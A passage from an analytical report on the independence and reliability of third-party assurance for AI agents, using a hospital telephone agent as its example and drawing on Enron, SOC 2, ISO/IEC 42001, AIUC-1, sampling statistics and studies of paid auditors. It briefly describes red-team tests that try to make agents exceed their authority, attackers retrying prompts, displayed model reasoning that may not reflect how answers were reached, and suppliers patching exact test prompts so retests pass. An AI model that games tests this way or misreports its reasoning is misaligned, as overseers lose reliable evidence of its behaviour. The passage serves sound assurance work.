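The firm may also have argued in public that the agent is safe, for example in a case study for other hospitals. Under the code, this is *advocacy*, which means promoting a client's position so far that it compromises the firm's objectivity. An alliance with the developer of the underlying model makes this worse, because a critical report on the agent would make the model harder to sell to the firm's other clients.

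*Familiarity* comes from long or close relationships. After a year working beside the hospital's IT staff, the firm's people will tend to accept the staff's explanations. American lawmakers had the same worry about financial auditors after several regional banks failed. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reports that the lawmakers recommended making companies change auditors periodically.

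*Intimidation* is pressure, real or perceived, that deters an assessor from acting objectively. The hospital could threaten to give the maintenance contract to a competitor, and a developer could threaten to end an alliance, though there is no sign that any developer has made this threat over an assurance report.

The usual safeguards are to use a separate team for the assurance and to have someone outside both teams review it. These help with familiarity, and a new team might notice the missing drug names. They help much less with self-interest, because a firm's partners share its profits and legal liabilities.

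The best argument for letting the firm assess the agent it installed is that it already knows how the agent works. The hospital would have to pay a new assessor to learn this, and the new assessor might still miss a weakness that the installers know about. The hospital could get most of the benefit of the installers' knowledge by paying them to brief an independent assessor.

### Which rules forbid it

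Whether the firm may accept the work depends on what kind of firm it is and what else it does for the hospital.

| Assessor | When the rule applies | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a company listed in the US | The firm audits the company's accounts | Designing or installing financial information systems, management functions, internal audit and several other services |
| Auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer in the EU | The firm audits the company's accounts | Designing financial IT systems or controls over financial information; it also caps permitted non-audit fees at 70% of average audit fees |
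| Accounting firm giving formal assurance on AI | Any client | Taking management responsibility for the system or controls it assures |
| Accredited certifier of management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001 | Any client | Consulting on management systems |
| Consultancy, start-up or testing firm without a licence or accreditation | No general rule | Only what its contract or its own policy forbids |

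The strictest rules protect financial statements. If the hospital belongs to a listed chain and the firm audits the chain's accounts, the rules bar it from installing an agent that produces billing data for those accounts. An agent that only books appointments might be allowed, because the ban covers financial systems. If another firm audits the accounts, these rules don't stop the installer from assuring the agent.

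The rules on formal assurance are broader, but they leave room for judgment. Under the US accounting profession's code, a firm loses its independence if it accepts responsibility for designing, implementing or maintaining the internal controls it will report on. It may still give advice if the client's managers make the decisions and take responsibility for them. A firm could therefore draft all the controls, have a hospital manager approve them, and argue that it had only advised. That argument would be weak if the hospital had hired the firm because none of its managers understood AI.

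Even an accounting firm can avoid the independence requirement by calling its work consulting. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit software company Caseware, who says that "assurance" is a regulated term in many places and that her company uses "evaluation report" instead. The wording is careful, but a hospital's insurer, for example, may not know that an evaluation and an assurance report can follow different rules.

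*Building Trust in AI* (2025), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American auditors, argues that independence and professional standards set auditors apart from other providers. This is a fair point about unlicensed competitors, since a start-up could install the hospital's agent, write its controls and issue a favorable report without breaking any professional rule. But auditors have this advantage only when they carry out a formal assurance engagement, which is one of many services they offer.

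Independence rules also affect which firms can form alliances with which developers, because American rules bar auditors from most business relationships with the listed companies they audit. Deloitte audits Microsoft, so it couldn't make a joint investment with the company like EY's. EY faces the same limits with Amazon and Alphabet, which it audits. In 2023 EY gave up a plan to split off its consulting business, which would have freed its consultants from these limits. Outsiders can't always tell where the limits apply. Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*, which summarises a Financial Times article from November 2025, reports that OpenAI wouldn't name its auditor, although a person close to the company said it was one of the Big Four.

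### Andersen and Enron

The American bans date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company audited by Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Some of those services, including tax work, were close to auditing, but Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls.

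Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The Powers report (2002), written for Enron's board, found that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had charged $5.7 million on top of its normal audit fees for advice connected with some of these deals. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on those deals. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

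The other threats were present too. Andersen staff worked permanently in Enron's offices, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to notes of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, Andersen removed one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from any role in advising on Enron. Bass had objected to Enron's methods, and Enron had complained about him.

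Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

It is hard to tell how much the advisory fees mattered, because the audit fee of $25 million a year would alone have given Andersen a strong reason to please Enron. The $5.7 million is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest, since it paid for advice on the same deals that the auditors later had to judge.

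Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors of listed companies from selling those companies eight kinds of service: bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or recruitment functions, investment services, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. Auditors can still sell an audit client tax advice and other services if the client's audit committee approves in advance. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors.

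The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let accounting firms sell the services it banned for audit clients to companies they don't audit, and that market has become large. For example, in August 2026 Deloitte launched a set of AI tools for clients' internal audit and Sarbanes-Oxley compliance (Deloitte, 2026). Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm and had broken away by the time of the scandal, doesn't have to turn down consulting clients because of conflicts with audit work.

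### Do advisory fees lower the quality of audits?

Researchers have looked for the effect in financial audits, where American companies have had to disclose since 2001 what they pay their auditors for other services. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as suspicious profits, later corrections to the accounts, and whether auditors warned that a company might fail.

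The best-known evidence of harm is *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), which covered about 3,000 companies. Companies that paid their auditor a larger share of its fees for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, which are adjustments based on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Managers can use these adjustments to make profits look better.

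Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged this in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*. A company that is growing or struggling may have unusual accruals and also need more consulting, without either causing the other. When they adjusted for companies' performance, the link between fees and accruals largely disappeared.

Warnings of failure are a more direct test, because an auditor who issues one may lose the client. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to issue a warning. The authors suggest that the risk of lawsuits and reputational damage kept auditors honest.

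*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), comes closest to the hospital's case because it separated the services by type. Companies that bought financial systems or internal audit from their auditors, two services that Congress banned, were not significantly more likely to correct their accounts later. But few companies had bought either, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Companies that bought a mix of unspecified services made more corrections, while those that bought tax services made fewer, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work.

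The prospect of future fees may weaken an audit more than the fees an auditor already earns. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits were weaker for clients that went on to buy much more in non-audit services from their auditors. They found little sign of this afterwards. An assurance report on a hospital's first AI agent could similarly lead to much more advisory work for the firm that writes it.

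On balance, these studies don't support the claim that advisory fees generally ruin audits, though the fees may still do harm in particular cases. The studies are weaker evidence about AI assurance. If lawsuits and reputation protected the audits that DeFond and colleagues studied, AI assurance probably has less protection, because it has few settled standards to sue over and few people can tell when a report is wrong. Most of the studies also compare total fees, and they rarely test what happens when a firm reports on a system it built.

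### The firms' own errors with AI

Assessors need to be competent as well as independent, and the firms' own use of AI has raised doubts about their competence, most famously in Australia. Outlook Business reports that Deloitte agreed to partially refund the federal government for a A$440,000 report (about US$290,000) after admitting that it had used generative AI. The report contained factual errors and cited sources that don't exist. The refund became public in October 2025, the same month Deloitte and Anthropic announced their alliance.

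The report was an assurance review of an automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references, which included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. The report seriously criticised the department's own system, so Deloitte doesn't seem to have gone easy on its client, but it failed to check its evidence.

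In November 2025 a Canadian news site found false citations in a health workforce plan for which the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a few citations. In February 2026 it emerged that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in a test on an internal AI course. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) points to further recent failures by large firms to control AI fabrications.

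These cases are good evidence of poor supervision. Checking that a source exists is one of the simplest controls on AI-written text, and Deloitte sells advice on such controls. Its reviewers missed false references in Australia, and again in Canada. AI assurance reports also depend on reviewers checking the evidence before signing. These reports are often confidential, so an outsider like Rudge might never see the mistakes.

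The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such errors happen or whether the firms can test an AI system. The Big Four write many reports, and nobody outside the firms knows how many contain invented sources. The people who write policy reports are usually not the specialists who test models. A fairer test would give several firms the same AI agent with known faults and count how many each firm found, as Van Goethem and colleagues did with website scanners.

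Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in Britain, told Kissin in June 2025 that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. Models change over time and don't always respond the same way to the same situation, and a firm could face large claims if a model it had assured went wrong. The formal services that PwC UK launched the following month cover a client's controls around its AI, which are easier to vouch for than the model's behaviour.

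## What an AI assurance report establishes

Reports on a supplier's controls and reports on its AI may both be called assurance, but they cover different things. What a hospital can conclude about its telephone agent depends on what the assessor examined, how much of it, against which criteria and when. A full report includes these details, which are missing from a badge on the supplier's website.

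### One engagement, step by step

If the company that supplies the hospital's agent hires an assessor, the two first agree on the *subject*, which is what the assessor will judge. It could be the agent, the supplier's security controls or how the supplier manages AI in general. A good result on one subject doesn't apply to another.

The *criteria* are the requirements the assessor compares the subject with. AIUC-1, for instance, requires safeguards that limit an agent's access to data according to its task and user. The supplier chooses the limits, so two suppliers with very different limits could both meet this criterion.

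The *scope* sets out which systems, services and dates the assessor covers. A supplier with three agents might submit only its best. Under SOC 2, a supplier that rents its language model may leave the model developer's controls out of scope, as long as the report discloses this. The supplier may also assume that customers operate some controls themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If the hospital doesn't do this, the supplier's clean report offers less protection than it seems to.

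Evidence varies in strength. A written policy shows what the supplier intended, a log shows what happened, and a test shows what the agent does when someone tries to make it misbehave. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns AIUC-1, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The assessor would collect the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on transactions and the records of what the agent did, and a tester would try to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC advises against treating a model's displayed reasoning as proof of how it reached an answer, because the model may not have followed those steps.

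Assessors rarely check everything, so they take a *sample*. To find out whether nurses reviewed the calls in which the agent mentioned a medicine, an assessor might pick 25 of those calls. The sample comes from the supplier's list of calls, so it can't reveal any that the list missed.

The *conclusion* can be clean, qualified (the controls worked except in a stated respect) or adverse, and an assessor without enough evidence may decline to give one. A SOC 2 report on the operation of controls also lists each test and its result. A clean conclusion can accompany several failed tests that the assessor didn't consider serious enough to change it, so the hospital should read the test results too.

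*Permitted readers* are the people the report is meant for. SOC 2 reports are for customers, regulators and others who know enough to interpret them, and suppliers usually ask for a confidentiality agreement before sharing them. A shorter public version, SOC 3, leaves out the tests and results. Anyone can see a certificate, but it contains little detail. Patients, who depend most on the agent, therefore get the least information.

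### How sure the assessor is, and about what period

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* requires the assessor to gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then state a positive conclusion, such as that the controls worked effectively. *Limited assurance* requires much less work, mostly asking questions and checking the figures for anything unusual, and the assessor states only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

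In the hospital's case, an assessor giving reasonable assurance would sample calls and look for the nurse's review of each. An assessor giving limited assurance might ask the managers how reviews work and compare the monthly totals, so a conclusion that "nothing came to light" would be weak evidence that the reviews took place.

Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage. SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance, but only about what the assessor examined. A report can give reasonable assurance that nurses reviewed the calls without giving reasonable assurance that patients heard the right dose.

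The dates a report covers matter as much as the level. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the supplier introduces a rule on 1 March that a senior engineer must approve every change to the agent's instructions. In a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the assessor could find the rule well designed even if everyone ignored it from the next day. For a Type 2 report covering March to August, the assessor would pick some of the changes from those months and look for the approvals. A young company may have only a Type 1 report because its controls have no history yet.

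### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

SOC 2 is the oldest of the three and the least specific to AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists its five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a supplier can leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate and is the area most relevant to an agent's mistakes.

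ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages, the first on documents and design and the second on whether the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and a company can exclude some if it justifies the choice. A supplier whose agent still made errors could earn the certificate if the supplier had a sound process for finding and handling them.

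AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. Its 15 July 2026 release had 51 requirements, excluding two retired ones, in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some are optional, including one to flag high-risk outputs for human review. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates may use different criteria, and a buyer should ask which version applies.

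AIUC-1's main advantage over the other two is that it requires outside testing at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's remit, invented facts and misuse of tools. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the test library has more than 5,000 scenarios and that a certificate lasts twelve months if the agent keeps passing its quarterly tests.

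None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. A supplier must have safeguards against invented facts and have outsiders test for them, but a hospital buying an agent can't tell from the requirements how often the agent may invent a fact and still pass. The hospital would need the test results and the testers' pass threshold. The two requirements on society, which concern cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, allow a company to "implement or document" its guardrails. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas, where paperwork alone can be enough.

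| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A service company's controls over security and, if chosen, four other areas | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who does it | A licensed US accounting firm | A certifier, normally one with accreditation | An auditor authorised by AIUC checks controls; AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate |
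| How often | Usually once a year | Every three years, with annual checks | Once a year, with tests every quarter |
| Does anyone test the AI's behaviour? | Not as a rule | Not necessarily; the certifier checks how the company evaluates its AI | Yes |
| What a pass does not mean | That the agent's answers are right | That any particular AI product is safe | That the agent is safe in the buyer's own setup, or fails less often than a published limit |

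A supplier can hold all three. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, has a Type 2 SOC 2 report and both certificates. Its software also supports audits against AIUC-1, so auditors can use an AIUC-1-certified product to decide whether other products qualify for the same certificate.

Even all three together don't cover the hospital's own setup. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled the AI properly. An agent might pass every test on the supplier's system, and the hospital might then connect it to more records than it needs.

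### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from insuring certified agents. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about AIUC-1. Each role brings in more money when more companies pass, and Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

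The auditors provide some separation from AIUC, but they need its permission to do the work. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm in California, announced its full authorisation in November. BSI, a British certifier, holds accreditation from three national bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but its authority for AIUC-1 audits comes from AIUC.

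AIUC also helps companies to pass. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and works with the company to close them, including on "technical implementation", before running the tests. This is the self-review threat from the accountants' code, because AIUC ends up testing safeguards that it helped to put in place. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and never advises, but AIUC does the technical testing.

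AIUC responds that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that safer agents could get better terms. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that nobody will buy the insurance if the requirements are too heavy, but the insurer pays for the failures if they are too light. The founders point to American fire insurers, who introduced building codes and inspections in the 18th century, and to insurers' support for testing electrical goods and cars.

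The argument is strongest for a company that pays claims with its own money. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an agent that designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses.

Suppose a supplier pays $100,000 for $5 million of cover. AIUC keeps $20,000 as commission and would also get a tenth of whatever remains after claims. In a year without claims, it earns $28,000. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays $5 million and AIUC loses its $8,000 share. A run of such losses might persuade the insurer to end the arrangement, which would hurt AIUC far more. AIUC therefore has an incentive to prevent them, but it is weaker and takes effect more slowly than the founders' examples suggest, and it doesn't apply to certified companies that buy no insurance. AI Frontiers'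 *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance because that would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments, whereas most of the capital at risk in AIUC's arrangement belongs to someone else.

Kvist also told Goldman that independent bodies, not Toyota, do car crash tests. AIUC is independent in that it doesn't make the agents it tests, but it has ties to the industry. Goldman reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has invested in AIUC, so he has a personal stake in a company that may certify agents built on Anthropic's models.

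AIUC acknowledged part of the problem in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance and warned that relying on a few assessors or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence". Mindgard found no public procedure for handling a certificate when an agent fails a quarterly test. Without one, the decision rests with a company that may lose a customer by withdrawing the certificate. Publishing a rule on failed retests would be an easy improvement.

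### A joint offering and a new draft of SOC 2

On 19 October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which owns SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two present their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments.

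Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls but usually not the agent's behaviour, which AIUC-1 tests. A licensed accounting firm also brings rules on independence that AIUC doesn't have to follow. Calling the combination "comprehensive" goes too far, though, since neither standard examines how the developer trained the underlying model or how a hospital sets up the agent. Buyers may also trust AIUC's tests more because the AICPA's name is next to them, even though the partnership doesn't remove AIUC's interest in the result.

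Ten days later Umesh reported that the AICPA had proposed revising the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The draft merges overlapping criteria and adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and automated decisions. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier. A report covering the twelve months from that date would reach customers in early 2029.

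In SOC 2, points of focus are guidance for interpreting a criterion, and a company doesn't have to satisfy every one. The listed topics would therefore give assessors more reason to ask whether a supplier monitors its model, but wouldn't require assessors to test the model themselves. A supplier that monitors a poor model well could still receive a clean report.

The AICPA has also proposed changing how companies describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). That may help buyers as much as new criteria would, because a hospital can't tell whether a report covers its AI agent if the description mentions only "the platform".

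### What a clean sample rules out

An assessor who finds no failures has shown that failures are probably not very common. How uncommon depends on the number of tests. If an agent fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

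For 25 tests the limit is about 11.3%, because an agent that failed that often would still pass all 25 about once in twenty attempts. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but 25 tests can't establish that. The last column of the table applies each limit to the health system with 3.2 million patient interactions a year.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
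|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 360,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 94,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | about 4,800 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | about 64 |

Even a large test will probably miss a rare error. If the agent gives a dangerous answer once in 50,000 calls, 2,000 tests have a 96% chance of missing it. It would take about 150,000 tests with no dangerous answers to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that.

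Auditors commonly check around 25 instances of a task that people repeat often, such as approving changes. For an automatic check in ordinary software, they may test a single case of each kind, because the same code gives the same result every time. An AI agent can answer the same question differently on two calls, so one correct answer establishes much less.

The total number of tests can also make an agent look more reliable than the results justify. KPMG's certified agent went through more than 900 tests, but they covered several kinds of failure. If an assessor divided 900 tests equally among nine kinds and saw no failures, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate for each kind would be 3%, not the 0.33% calculated from the total.

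The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Mindgard notes that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same kinds of attack. If 2,000 tests were small variations on 40 basic attacks, and an agent that resisted one version of an attack always resisted the others, the assessor would in effect have run 40 tests, and the limit would be about 7%.

Repairs before a retest cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 2,000 tests, and the supplier adds a rule against each of the 100 prompts. The agent will then pass all 2,000, but if the rules match only those prompts, it will still fail about 5% of new prompts. The assessor needs fresh tests to find out whether the supplier fixed the weakness.

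Attackers are the hardest case because they choose their inputs and keep trying. If each new attack has a 0.15% chance of working, someone who tries 1,000 has a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, and can then reuse it. A low failure rate in tests is therefore a much better guide to how often patients will have problems in ordinary calls than to whether a determined attacker will succeed.

All of these figures are also reliable only if the assessor ran the tests it reports. Critics of Delve, a compliance start-up, have disputed that this happened for some of its clients.

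### When the model changes

A finding about an agent's behaviour applies to the version the assessor tested. AIUC's list of changes that should lead to a new assessment includes a new model version, altered instructions, new tools, wider permissions, a different group of customers and newly discovered threats. A busy supplier could make one of these changes every week.

AIUC prefers to reassess only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is untouched. That is reasonable for a new tool but much harder to justify for a new model, because all of the agent's answers come from the model.

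If a supplier switches models at a random point between two quarterly tests, the next test will be six and a half weeks away on average, and an agent with 3.2 million calls a year would handle 400,000 in that time. Until that test, the hospital depends on the supplier's own testing. AIUC-1 requires suppliers to test important changes before release and to make a named person responsible for approving them. Its guidance gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of an important change. But an agent whose accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99% would make ten times as many errors, even though its score would drop by less than one percentage point.

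A SOC 2 report that covers January to December 2026 might appear in February 2027 and remain the latest available for a year, by which time some of its evidence would be two years old. Suppliers often cover the time since the reporting period with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state that nothing important has changed, but no assessor checks it.

Findings under ISO/IEC 42001 stay valid longer, since a rule on who must approve a new model can remain in force through several models. They also provide less evidence of how the current model behaves. A hospital that wants current evidence can require its supplier to announce model changes in advance. It can also keep its own set of test calls to run before each change takes effect.

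## Who pays the assessor and how that changes the findings

Most suppliers of AI agents choose and pay the firm that assesses them, an arrangement known as *auditee-pays*. A supplier that dislikes one assessor's findings can hire another next year. Nobody has measured how much this distorts findings about AI, but researchers have studied the same arrangement in pollution audits, car inspections and credit ratings.

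### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor motivated only by money discovers that a hospital's telephone agent should fail. It can report the failure and lose the supplier as a client, or it can pass the agent and hope that nobody finds out. Reporting the failure is the more profitable choice if

*p* × *L* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false pass, *L* is what the assessor would then lose, and *V* is the future profit from keeping the client.

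If the supplier brings the assessor $80,000 a year in profit and would stay for five years, *V* is $400,000. With a 5% chance of exposure, the assessor will be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $8 million. With a 40% chance, the threshold falls to $1 million. Raising the chance of exposure is often more practical than raising the penalty, because a small firm that can't pay $8 million will go bankrupt.

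The condition assumes that the assessor always loses the client after an honest report. If that happened only half the time, the assessor would have $200,000 at stake and the required losses would halve. But strictness can also deter other clients. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* describes Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe's study of 358 American audit firms over 13 years. An audit firm's growth in clients was 2.2% lower on average for each serious flaw it reported in a client's internal controls. Strictness may not explain all of the difference, because firms that report many flaws may have weaker clients and grow slowly for that reason.

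Large audit firms may be safer because they have more to lose. The classic version of this argument is in *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). If one false report would drive away an auditor's other clients, cheating would cost it the profit from those clients. The table shows how many other clients, each worth $400,000, an assessor would need to have at stake.

| Chance of exposure | Loss must exceed | Fewest other clients at stake |
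|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | 21 |
| 10% | $4 million | 11 |
| 20% | $2 million | 6 |
| 40% | $1 million | 3 |

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had thousands of other clients to lose. One explanation is that the people who decide what to report work in a local office, where one client can matter a great deal. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined 499 offices of the five largest American accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up more than about 0.2% of a firm's business, but the average client made up around 8% of its local office's business.

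Even so, Reynolds and Francis found no sign of leniency towards important clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash, those that mattered more to their auditor's local office were more likely to receive a warning that they might fail, probably because a scandal or lawsuit over a large client does the auditor more damage. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the American securities regulator as evidence against banning auditors from consulting for their audit clients. Enron collapsed the following year. The finding describes the average office, so it can be correct even if an office is lenient towards the exceptional client whose failure does the most harm.

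DeAngelo's argument is least reassuring for specialist AI evaluators, because there are few leading developers. An evaluator with four equally valuable clients could lose only three others if it were caught favouring one, so the chance of exposure would have to be more than one in three to deter it. This calculation includes only money, though, and many of these evaluators are non-profits whose staff care about other things too.

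### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment changes findings comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. For example, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

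These safeguards had little effect. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480), but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors had almost no chance of being caught.

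Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had to use auditors the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

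The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. For particles in chimney gas, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

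The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the reduction can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new terms still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

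Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms, mostly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

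Random assignment and payment from a central pool removed most of the profit from pleasing a client, and repeat measurements made inaccurate reports more likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues couldn't tell how much each change contributed because they introduced most of the changes together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they hadn't randomised its timing.

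They argue that the parts work best together. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work. The trial therefore gives much weaker support to an AI scheme that changes only who pays the assessor than to one that also repeats some of the tests.

### Car inspections and competition

More competition between assessors can make assessments worse if customers want to pass rather than learn the truth, as has happened with car inspections.

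In New York, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by the state, so they can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for location and for the cars' model, age and mileage, it found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, a little over one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed instead with each extra rival.

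The effect of extra rivals nearby is small, but its pattern suggests cheating. Rivals made no difference at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. They also made almost no difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, which are harder to pass fraudulently because mechanics can't erase the stored fault codes just before the test as easily as on older cars.

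Garages stood to lose much more than the test fee of $11 to $27. Servicing and repairing one popular model costs over $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back for the next test. Similarly, the advisory work an accounting firm hopes to win can make up most of *V*.

Most of the harm that competition does to inspection standards seems to come from the first competitor. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied over 15 million inspections of older cars in Chile, where about half of the local markets had only one inspection company and the government decides when to admit another. When it admitted a second company, the chance that a car passed its combined emissions and safety inspection at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to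 about 95%, so companies rejected about half as many polluting cars.

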